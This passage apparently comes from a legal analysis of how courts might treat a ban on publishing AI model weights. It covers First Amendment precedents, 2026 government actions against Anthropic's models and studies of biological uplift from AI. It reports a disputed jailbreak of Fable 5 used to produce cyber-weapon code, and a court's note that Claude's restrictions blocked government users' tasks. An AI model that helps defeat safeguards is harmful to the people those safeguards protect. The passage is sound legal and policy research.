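The government had also filed classified evidence that TikTok and its lawyers could not see. In a footnote, the justices said they based their decision on the public record alone. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, welcomed this. He wrote that a party should normally be able to see the evidence against it and show that it is untrue, though he thought Congress might find a fair way to handle secret evidence in such cases.

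The Court did not decide whether judges may ever rely on secret evidence to uphold a restriction on speech. In a case about AI and biological weapons, the government might have intelligence about groups seeking a pathogen that it is unwilling to reveal. Judges who followed the approach in *TikTok* would set that intelligence aside and decide the case on the public evidence, much of which would come from experiments.

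Gorsuch doubted that the law was content-neutral, but he thought it served a compelling interest and was tailored closely enough to it. He reviewed the alternatives in more detail than the majority did. He reasoned, for example, that warning TikTok's users would not protect the people in their contact lists, and that Chinese agents would not fear American penalties for taking data. He said he did not know whether the law would work, because China might turn to another app. Justice Sotomayor joined most of the main opinion but thought the First Amendment plainly applied, because TikTok chooses and arranges what its users see.

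The justices decided the case only a week after hearing it on January 10. In the main opinion, the Court stressed the "inherent narrowness" of its ruling, so a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own analysis.

### A ban that nobody enforced

The ban took effect two days after the ruling, but the government did not enforce it. On January 20, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to wait 75 days before enforcing it, and he extended the pause several times while his administration negotiated a sale. The law allowed only one extension, of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified progress toward a sale. In January 2026, a deal moved the American business into a new company in which ByteDance kept a minority stake.

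The pause is little evidence of whether the prediction was correct. Congress made the prediction, a president chose not to act on it, and a law designed to force a sale leaves some room for delay while buyers negotiate. A year without reported harm would not prove that the danger was imaginary either, since the public might never learn that China had copied the data.

However, the pause undermines the claim of urgency. If officials had believed that every month of ordinary use exposed 170 million people to a serious risk of espionage, they probably would not have waited a year. Judges defer on national security partly because they trust officials to take threats seriously and assess them well. The next time the government claims that a danger is urgent, a developer could cite TikTok to argue for requiring more evidence.

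### The Pentagon Papers

In June 1971, *The New York Times* and then *The Washington Post* began publishing articles based on a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. Daniel Ellsberg, a former government analyst, had leaked it. The Nixon administration asked the courts to stop publication, predicting "grave and irreparable" injury to the country, and gave the judges a sealed list of the items that worried it most.

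The Supreme Court ruled six to three for the newspapers in *New York Times Co. v. United States* on June 30. A short unsigned opinion held only that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying an order against publication. All nine justices also wrote separate opinions, and those in the majority disagreed about what the government would have had to prove.

Justice Black thought no prediction could justify stopping the press, and Justice Douglas largely agreed. Justice Brennan would have required proof that publication "must inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to endangering a troopship at sea. He was willing to assume that the government could suppress information that would set off a nuclear holocaust, but the government had not even alleged such a danger. Justice Stewart, joined by Justice White, asked whether disclosure would "surely result in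 direct, immediate, and irreparable damage."

White's own opinion shows how demanding these tests are. After reading the most sensitive documents, he was confident that publishing them would substantially damage the public interest, but he still voted for the newspapers. He gave weight to the fact that Congress had not authorized the government to seek orders blocking publication, and suggested that the government might be able to prosecute the newspapers after they published. Justice Marshall relied entirely on the lack of authorization. Congress had considered giving the executive this power and had declined.

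Justice Harlan, writing for the three dissenters, would have deferred almost completely. He thought judges should confirm that the subject fell within the president's power over foreign affairs and that the responsible cabinet secretary had personally considered the danger, but should not decide for themselves how harmful publication would be. If two more justices had agreed with him, the case would have looked much like *Holder*.

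The forecast seems to have been wrong. Erwin Griswold, who argued the case for the government as Solicitor General, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication. The secret history ended in 1968, so it contained few current plans for an enemy to exploit. A file that still works years after publication could be more dangerous, but the case is still a reason to be cautious about official predictions that judges cannot easily check.

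### Legislative findings in *Landmark*

The executive acted without a statute in the Pentagon Papers case, but *Landmark Communications v. Virginia* (1978) involved a law passed by a legislature. Virginia had made it a crime to reveal confidential proceedings of the commission that investigates complaints against judges. A Landmark newspaper accurately reported that the commission was investigating a particular judge, and a court fined the company $500.

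Virginia's highest court upheld the conviction, relying partly on the legislature's view that such disclosures endangered the justice system. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed without dissent. "Deference to a legislative finding cannot limit judicial inquiry when First Amendment rights are ..." Chief Justice Burger wrote. Judges had to examine for themselves how imminent and serious the danger was, because otherwise legislatures could set the limits of free speech by declaring speech dangerous.

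Burger then looked for evidence and found "little more than assertion and conjecture." More than 40 states had similar commissions and had not found it necessary to punish outsiders for disclosures.

*Landmark* is hard to reconcile with the deference in *Turner*, although the Court has never overruled either. The best explanation for the difference is that Virginia was punishing a newspaper for publishing the truth about public officials, while Congress was regulating the cable industry for reasons unrelated to content. Under the sample statute, a developer would cite *Landmark* to argue that judges should assess the danger of a published model themselves, regardless of what Congress declared in section 1.

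### Gun files in the Fifth Circuit

Courts put national security ahead of publication in an earlier case brought by Defense Distributed, the company behind the New Jersey dispute over printable guns. In 2013, the State Department told the company to take its files offline because posting them where anyone abroad could download them might count as exporting weapons data without a license. The company complied, then sued in 2015 and asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would let it publish while the case continued.

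In 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, refused by two votes to one to let the company publish the files while the lawsuit continued. The majority compared the harm that a mistake would cause each side, without deciding whether the company was likely to win its First Amendment claim. Wrongly blocking the files would deprive the company of its right to publish for a time, while wrongly allowing them would leave copies on foreign websites essentially forever, even if the government later won.

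Judge Edith Jones dissented because she thought the State Department was imposing a prior restraint on Americans' speech and would probably lose the case. The department settled in 2018 and agreed to let the company publish, so the Fifth Circuit never ruled on how much evidence the government needed. A court in Seattle soon blocked the files again in a lawsuit by several states.

The majority's comparison would help the government in a case about model weights, which are just as hard to recall. But it depends on irreversibility, and almost anything posted online is irreversible. Unless a court also considers how likely the harm is, it could use this reasoning to delay the publication of any file that officials connected to national security. The Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers even though that publication couldn't be undone either.

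### What decides how much courts defer

Courts have deferred most when the government was trying to cut off a foreign organization. The organization was a designated terrorist group in *Holder* and a company subject to Chinese law in *TikTok*. The Pentagon Papers case concerned a war the country was still fighting, but that connection to foreign affairs was not enough because the government wanted to silence American publishers.

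Deference also depends on whether the government restricts publication or something else. The law in *TikTok* regulated who owned a company, and the ban in *Holder* applied to teaching coordinated with a terrorist group, not to independent speech. The Pentagon Papers and *Landmark* involved publication to the general public, and in both the Court demanded much stronger proof. The Fifth Circuit's ruling is an exception, but it concerned files that help make weapons and decided only what would happen during the lawsuit.

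Legislative support helps the government but doesn't guarantee that it wins. White and Marshall might have voted differently in the 1971 Pentagon Papers case if a statute had authorized the injunctions. In *Holder* and *TikTok*, Congress and the executive agreed, and the justices treated that agreement as a reason to respect their judgment. In *Landmark*, Virginia lost even though its legislature had clearly approved the law.

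The specificity of the threat explains these outcomes less than one might expect. The government won *TikTok* after describing a fairly specific danger, but it also won *Holder* with general statements about support of all kinds. Specific evidence probably matters more when the other features of a case favor the speaker. The cases are too few to separate these influences with confidence, and those involving foreign organizations were also the ones that did not involve independent publication.

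The sample statute would have Congress's support, but it would restrict American developers who publish to everyone, and the feared attackers would be unidentified and might also be American. It is closer to the Pentagon Papers case than to *TikTok* on the features that seem to matter most. The government could reply that newspapers inform the public about its leaders, while model weights would help an attacker carry out a task.

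### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, courts reviewed the government's security judgments about Anthropic, the American AI company that develops the Claude models, in a dispute over how the military could use them. Anthropic had refused to let the Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The department declared the company a supply chain risk and excluded Claude from its systems.

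According to Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), a federal judge in California set that designation aside on August 27. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the government's record as "slim." Thayer objects that the ruling gave too little weight to the military's need to know that a supplier's product will work when required.

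A month later, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges found "ample support" for the exclusion under a supply chain law. They pointed out that Claude's built-in restrictions had already stopped it from doing tasks for government users. They also rejected Anthropic's First Amendment claim that the department was punishing its advocacy of AI safety, because they thought the department had acted over a contract term, as Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) recounts. The dissenting judge thought the statute did not authorize the exclusion and did not rule on the First Amendment claim.

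Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant one. Even if the ruling stands, it would do little to support a publication ban, because the government has much more freedom to choose its own suppliers than to tell a company what it may publish.

### The June 2026 directive

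The government has come closest to testing its power over the release of an AI model in an 18-day dispute with Anthropic. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent a letter saying Anthropic needed a license before giving any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement applied inside and outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for every customer that day.

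Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which imposes an export license requirement on a single company immediately and without public notice. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for concern about such exports, but it found no precedent for applying the rule to every foreign person.

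The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. The essay also questions whether Commerce had the power to act, because a user who prompts a model and reads its reply never receives its weights or code. Commerce had long told companies that remote access to software was not an export.

### Two accounts of a jailbreak

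The factual dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out both sides. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5 that could make a cyber weapon work. He said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had issued the order only after it refused.

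Anthropic, by contrast, said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. It added that testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a method that defeated them broadly.

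Anthropic was in effect arguing that withdrawing Fable 5 would not deprive attackers of much if other available models could do the same work. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and a court applying *Brown* might have treated that as a sign that the government did not take the danger seriously. The omission would matter less under *TikTok*, because the government need not address every part of a problem at once. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in describing the jailbreak as trivial, and an outsider could not tell which account was more accurate without seeing the demonstration.

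In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that officials had acted on their own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. S&P Global (2026) also reports that he said other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

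In *Holder*, the justices could at least read an affidavit. If a court had reviewed the June order, it would have needed to know what the tester asked the model to do, how well the resulting code worked, and whether other models could produce it. Outside experts could have helped answer these technical questions. Expertise in foreign intelligence would have been more useful for judging who might exploit the jailbreak.

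### The lawsuit that ended early

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued on June 23. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to cancel the order. Anthropic did not join the suit.

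Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers. It also claimed that the models and their output were "informational materials," which Congress has exempted from some economic sanctions, partly to protect the free flow of information. A judge could have decided the case on either ground without asking whether the predicted cyberattacks were likely.

On June 26, three days after Legion sued, Commerce let some trusted organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the whole order on June 30. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post on X in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added more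 safeguards.

The withdrawal is consistent with both sides' accounts. The danger may have been real until the new safeguards reduced it, or officials may have realized that they had overreacted. Legion's lawyers at Spencer Fane confirm that it dropped its suit once access returned, so no court examined the evidence. One of those lawyers, Diana Shutzer, complained that an agency had been able to shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process." She was speaking for a client, but the government had not published any evidence that would rebut her complaint.

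### Closed models and published weights

The June order concerned access to models that stayed on Anthropic's servers. The government could therefore act first and reconsider later, and Anthropic could change its safeguards and switch the models back on. Neither would be possible after a developer published a model's weights. Officials who feared misuse would have to act before publication, with test results but no experience of how people would use the published model.

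A ban on publishing weights would also face some First Amendment objections that an order limited to foreign users can avoid because, as the Supreme Court noted in *TikTok*, foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. A developer cannot post a file for everyone in the United States and keep it from everyone else, so the ban would restrict an American audience as well as an American speaker.

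Existing export rules may not cover published model weights. The Harvard Law Review essay points to an exception for software that has been widely disseminated. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* formally rescinded the January 2025 controls on model weights, which the government had never enforced.

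## Weighing a small probability against an enormous harm

Officials who want to stop a developer from publishing a model's weights can rarely show that an attack is likely, but they can argue that one would be terrible and that publication would make it somewhat more likely. In 1950, Judge Learned Hand of the federal appeals court in New York wrote a rule for weighing such dangers when he had to decide whether leaders of the American Communist Party should go to prison for what they taught. Four Supreme Court justices adopted his rule in 1951.

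### Hand's formula

The Smith Act of 1940 made it a crime to advocate overthrowing the US government by force, or to organize a group that did. In 1948, prosecutors charged the Communist Party's leaders with conspiring to do both, but not with attempting a revolution. After a nine-month trial, a jury convicted all eleven defendants, and ten of them each received five years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

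At the time, the government generally had to show that such speech created a "clear and present danger" of serious harm, a phrase Justice Holmes had introduced in 1919. Hand had to apply that test, but prosecutors had presented no evidence of a present danger of revolution, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Dennis v. United States*. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Dennis v. United States* recounts that he asked "how long a government, having discovered such a conspiracy, must wait." He answered that judges should take the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability," and decide whether it justified the restriction on speech needed to avoid the danger. Under this rule, a more serious harm could justify a restriction even if it was less likely. Hand apparently still preferred an approach more protective of speech that he had taken decades earlier, according to the University of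 Baltimore's notes on the case, *Dennis v. United States*.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dennis v. United States* (1951), Chief Justice Vinson adopted Hand's rule and upheld the convictions. Three justices joined his opinion, two more agreed with the result, and two dissented.

Vinson applied the formula so that improbability became almost irrelevant. He defined the evil as an attempt at revolution, even one "doomed from the outset," so the defendants' slim chance of success did not help them. He pointed to the party's strict discipline, uprisings in other countries, and tense relations with governments that shared the defendants' ideology, without estimating how likely an attempt was. The party had attempted nothing between 1945 and 1948, but Vinson thought it enough that a group was ready to try, writing that "we cannot bind the Government to wait until the catalyst is added" if the ingredients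 of a reaction are present.

He also approved of the trial judge's decision to rule on the danger himself instead of leaving it to the jury. A few judges therefore decided how dangerous the party was, largely from their general impression of world affairs. An essay excerpted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) argues that in every speech-crime case it reviews except *Dennis*, the speech clearly caused serious social harm or had an obvious potential to.

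### Incitement and instruction

Eighteen years later, in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader under an Ohio law against advocating crime or violence as a means of political reform. The Court held that a state may punish someone for urging others to break the law only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. The government therefore has to show intent, imminence and likelihood. Someone who urges others to start a revolution at some indefinite future time can't be prosecuted for saying so, however destructive the revolution would be.

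The Court applied the imminence requirement strictly in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973). Police had moved a group of demonstrators to the curb, and one of them shouted that they would take the street "later" or "again." The justices reversed his conviction. Healy (2009), in *Brandenburg in a Time of Terror*, points out that the demonstrator's words could have led to illegal conduct the same day, which suggests that "imminent" means more or less immediate.

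*Brandenburg* cited *Dennis* without overruling it, but Healy calls *Dennis* a remnant of abandoned doctrine. He notes that the Court never explained how likely the crime must be, or whether the required likelihood falls as the crime becomes more serious. He would generally require a "substantial chance" or "fair probability" of a crime within several days, and would adjust this standard only at the margins for extremely minor or extremely serious crimes. Under his approach, the gravity of the crime still matters, but far less than under Hand's formula.

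The *Brandenburg* test is about advocacy, and a protocol for growing a virus can help someone commit a crime without recommending it. A developer would still like the test to govern model weights, because the sample statute would almost certainly fail it. Developers do not normally publish weights in order to cause attacks, and an attacker would need a lot of time to turn a downloaded file into a working pathogen.

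Volokh's *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005) explains why the imminence requirement is a poor fit for such information. Courts protect calls for crime at some later date because listeners have time to cool down and other people have time to argue back. But instructions appeal to people who plan. Bomb-making advice is at least as dangerous months before a bombing as it is the day before, and counterarguments don't make correct instructions less effective.

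When Volokh wrote, no Supreme Court decision squarely covered speech that helps people commit crimes. Justice Stevens, writing only for himself, had noted this in 2002 and suggested that *Brandenburg* should not apply to some speech that "performs a teaching function." Lower courts disagreed. The Fourth Circuit held in 1997 that the publisher of a manual for contract killers could be liable for murders the manual facilitated. The Ninth Circuit applied *Brandenburg* to a former gang leader's advice on keeping members loyal and ruled that the First Amendment protected it.

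The essay on The Volokh Conspiracy proposes a middle position in which courts would look for harm in every speech crime, including those that do not involve incitement or threats, so that prosecutors could not avoid the First Amendment by changing the charge. A judge who followed this approach in a case about model weights would still need to decide how to treat an enormous but improbable harm.

### The expected harm of a release

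Vinson warned that Hand's rule was not "a neat, mathematical formulary." Writing it as arithmetic is still useful, because it shows what a developer and the government would be disagreeing about. The expected harm of a publication is the change in probability that it causes, multiplied by the loss if the harm occurs:

> expected harm = (chance of an attack with publication − chance without it) × loss from an attack

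Suppose the chance of a biological attack that kills one million people is 0.10 percent a year, and a certain release would raise it to 0.12 percent. Multiplying the increase of 0.02 percentage points by one million deaths gives 200 additional expected deaths a year. This figure is a long-run average. In nearly every year the release would cause no deaths, but about once in 5,000 years it would lead to an attack that would not otherwise have happened.

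Other estimates of the change give very different answers, even though the loss stays the same:

| Yearly chance without the release | Yearly chance with it | Change | Added expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 0.10% | none | 0 |
| 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.02 percentage points | 200 |
| 0.10% | 1.10% | 1 percentage point | 10,000 |

The government and the developer could agree on how terrible an attack would be and still disagree about whether the release is harmless or extremely dangerous, because they dispute how much the release would raise the probability of an attack.

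The baseline also matters. In the middle row, the total risk after the release is 1,200 expected deaths a year, but 1,000 of those were expected without it. A government lawyer who used the total would blame the release for six times the harm it adds. Hand's wording makes this mistake easy, because he discounted the evil by its improbability without asking how probable it would have been if the defendants had kept quiet.

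Experiments and comparisons with other available models could narrow the range of estimates for the change, but not to a single figure. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* distinguishes ordinary risk, where regulators can assign a probability, from cases where they can give only a range or no probability at all. If experts could say only that the change was between zero and one percentage point, the expected harm would be between zero and 10,000 deaths a year. Using the midpoint of 5,000 would look more precise, but no additional evidence would support it.

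Publication could also reduce the expected harm. Volokh warns that restricting dangerous information may hinder defensive research more than it hinders attackers. He mentions a 2001 paper on making a vaccine-resistant mousepox virus, which alerted governments to a threat but also made the threat worse. A published model that helped researchers develop vaccines quickly enough could save lives overall, even if it made attacks slightly more likely, because an attack might kill fewer people.

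### Why courts might ignore small probabilities

Even if everyone accepted the figure of 200 deaths, a judge would still have to compare it with the value of publishing the weights. Volokh doubts that courts can do this in a principled way. Judges have no common unit for measuring speech against harm, so balancing tends to mean following intuition, which the speaker's politics can easily influence.

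Masur (2007), in *Probability Thresholds*, argues that the Supreme Court has used a probability threshold in cases that set speech against national security, rather than the straightforward cost-benefit analysis that many scholars and lower courts assumed it applied. Under this approach, a threat that falls below a minimum likelihood does not count at all, however large the harm would be.

Masur defends the threshold as a correction for predictable errors. The government usually knows more about a threat than the speaker does, so the speaker has trouble disputing the official estimate. Judges, like other people without training in risk, also tend to exaggerate dangers that are very unlikely but frightening. If both problems push estimates upward, a court that multiplied probability by harm would consistently overestimate the expected harm. Even a seemingly trivial mistake, such as taking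 a 0.01 percent chance for a 0.03 percent chance, would triple the result.

Researchers can partly check how well officials judge uncertainty. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) studies overconfidence using more than 60,000 estimates by nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Overconfidence would be a reason to distrust the government's numbers, but it differs from the bias Masur describes, because an overconfident official could just as well be too sure that an attack will never happen.

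Sunstein (2019), in *Does the Clear and Present Danger Test Survive Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, finds it harder than Masur does to explain why speech should get special treatment. American regulators routinely ask whether a rule's benefits justify its costs, yet officials may not restrict political speech on that ground. Sunstein uses "clear and present danger" for the modern test, which requires likely and imminent lawlessness. One possible defense of this test is that nobody can quantify the costs and benefits of speech. Sunstein takes the difficulty seriously but thinks judges could still weigh those costs and benefits informally.

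He is more persuaded by the argument that officials are biased when they assess speech, especially speech they dislike, but he thinks safeguards within government could reduce the bias. The evaluator in the sample statute might be such a safeguard if it were independent of the officials who wanted the ban and if outside experts could check its tests.

Sunstein's preferred defense of the test is that the speech it protected did not turn out to be especially harmful. He thinks this was probably true in the United States from 1960 to 2001, but is less sure about the period since, given terrorist recruitment and some kinds of false news. Because this defense rests on experience, it can fail when circumstances change. It is also weaker for very rare catastrophes, since forty years without one do little to rule them out, and it concerns political speech, not working instructions for causing a pandemic.

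Other scholars would let judges weigh a wider range of risks. Vermeule, in *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, criticizes constitutional rules that guard against one kind of risk and ignore others, and argues for weighing all the risks of acting and of not acting. A fixed threshold protects against censorship but does not account for the risk of an attack. *Free Speech Consequentialism*, a 2016 article, is more cautious, arguing that courts should weigh the harms of speech sparingly and count only harms comparable to those that conduct causes. Deaths from a pathogen would easily qualify, so that limit would not protect a developer.

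### Volokh's exception for mass deaths

Volokh would protect most published information that helps criminals, even murderers. In his view, protecting free speech means accepting a few extra deaths on top of the more than 17,000 homicides a year at the time. He makes a tentative exception for information that could help someone kill tens of thousands of people in one incident, such as instructions for nuclear or biological weapons. He argues that free speech rules developed around ordinary dangers and may not suit dangers many times greater.

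This is different from minimizing expected deaths. Suppose a book on poisons led to 200 additional murders every year, one at a time. Its expected harm would equal that of the release in the middle row of the table, but only the release would fall within the exception. The distinction is defensible because a country can recover more easily from many separate murders than from a million deaths at once, and because an exception for anything that might cause a murder would cover chemistry textbooks and crime novels.

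Volokh would allow a restriction if the possible harm is terrible enough, without asking judges to estimate how likely an attack is. He acknowledges that a standard analysis would multiply the harm by its probability, but thinks the probability is too hard to estimate for this to be useful in practice. Masur also distrusts courts' estimates, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that courts should disregard a harm that is too unlikely, however terrible it is.

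*United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), in which a federal judge stopped a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, shows the danger of relying on severity. Few harms are more severe than those a hydrogen bomb can cause, but Volokh doubts that the article put national security at serious risk. Building one takes an industrial base that only advanced countries have, and their scientists could probably have worked out the design themselves.

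Volokh would permit restrictions only on speech that *substantially* facilitates a crime, and he observes that one more copy of widely available information gives a criminal little extra help. To apply this reasoning, a court would have to ask how much difference the publication makes to someone trying to build a weapon, which is a large part of how much publication changes the probability of harm. The court could avoid guessing how many such people there are, which would make the evidence easier to gather but leave attackers' intentions out of the estimate.

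### Thresholds and multiplication at the extremes

A fixed probability threshold gives strange results when possible harms differ greatly in size. If a court ignored any publication that added less than one percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster, it would ignore the release that adds 200 expected deaths, because that release adds only 0.02 points. It would still consider a pamphlet that added two points to the yearly chance of a riot killing ten people, although the pamphlet's expected toll is one death every five years.

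The threshold also fails when small risks accumulate. If fifty releases each added 0.02 points, a court considering them one by one would dismiss every case, even though together they would add a full point, or 10,000 expected deaths a year. Later releases might add less than earlier ones, because attackers would already have most of the help they needed, but the court would still overlook the combined risk.

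Pure multiplication fails in the opposite direction, because it lets an official justify suppressing a paper just by describing a big enough disaster. Suppose an official claims that a physics paper has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to the death of all of the roughly eight billion people alive. The expected toll is 8,000 deaths, forty times that of the release in the example. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected toll would be eight, and no expert could tell a court which of these chances was right.

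A post on the blog Reflective Altruism, *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), quotes an argument of this form about how to set priorities under uncertainty. The argument is that if a single credible model implies extremely high stakes, giving that model 1 percent credence is enough to make the expected stakes high, and it "hardly matters" how many other models imply low ones. If a court reasoned this way, the government could win with one expert who predicted catastrophe, even if the developer called ninety-nine who disagreed.

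One remedy is to become more skeptical as the claimed loss grows. The philosopher Richard Chappell suggests that astronomical stakes in some thought experiments indicate a proportionately negligible probability. If courts reasoned this way, an official who multiplied the claimed death toll by a thousand would gain nothing, because the court would divide the probability by a thousand. Chappell does not apply this to every large number, and finds the stakes of preventing human extinction much more credible. Courts would need a similar distinction to avoid ignoring real catastrophes.

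A judge could follow Hand in letting the government show a lower probability of harm when the harm would be graver, but count only the losses and changes in probability that the record supports. Under *Shrink Missouri*, the evidence required already varies with the novelty and plausibility of the government's justification, but no Supreme Court majority has adopted a similar rule for the gravity of harm from technical information. If support in the record had been required in *Dennis*, the case would have been much harder for the government, because Vinson had little evidence that the defendants' teaching made a revolution more likely.

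The government could support the example's estimate of the loss fairly easily, since natural pandemics have killed millions of people. It would have far more trouble supporting the increase from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. No study can measure that increase directly, but researchers have measured one component of it, which is how much AI models help people attempting the laboratory work.

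## What the biological uplift studies found

Researchers measure biological uplift by comparing people who have an AI model and the internet with people who have only the internet. In a randomized controlled trial, they assign people to the two groups at random.

The first trials tested written plans and answers, not laboratory work. In a 2024 study for RAND, a nonprofit research organization, Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked 36 people to plan a biological attack. Those with a language model did not produce significantly better plans than those with only the internet. The same year, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on written questions. Experts with access to GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but differences this small could have arisen by chance. RAND's participants used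 public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to answer, while OpenAI supplied a research version that refused less often. Developers have replaced all of these models several times since, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of laboratory work. LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial between June and August 2025.

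The study recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half were studying biology or a related science, so they were lab novices but not typical members of the public. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 used the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the filters that normally screen out dangerous biology questions, and everyone had four hours of training in using such models before learning which group they were in.

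Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Using only harmless materials, they worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organizers told them what to achieve but not how, and nobody could ask another person for help. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

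Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues chose as its main measure whether a person completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the people with models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of those who had only the internet (6.6 percent). The numbers below are calculated from the success rates and ratios the researchers published.

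| Task | Succeeded with models (of 77) | Succeeded with internet only (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out liquids | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) |
| Growing cells | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) |
| Assembling DNA | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) |
| Measuring genetic material | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) |
| All three central tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |

### Nine finishers

Only nine people in the trial completed the central tasks, five in the internet group and four in the model group, which is too few to show much about the models. Two more finishers would have put the model group ahead, but it would have needed about 13 finishers for its lead to be statistically significant under the test the researchers had chosen.

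Hong and colleagues calculate that the true completion rate with models could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. The models could therefore have helped participants modestly, made no difference, or hindered them.

The trial ended up this way because the tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group to finish. Experts and skilled forecasters surveyed separately had predicted 12 and 27 percent. Because so few people finished, the trial had little statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect. It would have had about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect if models had doubled the odds of finishing, and about a 73 percent chance if they had tripled them.

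Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect." That is true of the effect the group had planned for, an increase of more than 20 percentage points, which is well outside the plausible range's upper limit of about seven points. But a doubling from 6.6 to about 13 percent would fit within that range, and a government lawyer could reasonably call that large.

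### Signs of a modest benefit

The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where people with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average, but even this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 percent of those with models succeeded, compared with 63 percent of those without, and that difference was significant. However, this was one of several comparisons, and making more comparisons raises the chance that one will look significant by luck.

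Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps and counted how many people reached each one. For 21 of the 22 steps, more people in the model group than in the comparison group reached the step. Models seem to have helped novices start the tasks and get further, though this help rarely led them to finish. The 21 results are not independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones.

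The researchers combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit was 85.5 percent. This is the best single estimate from the trial, but the researchers chose the analysis after the trial, and it assumes that results on one task are evidence about the others.

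A much smaller laboratory study, published by Romero-Severson and colleagues in December 2025, had a similar result. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research center, tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Those with a model did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and with ten people only a very large effect would have been.

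### A much larger effect on a computer

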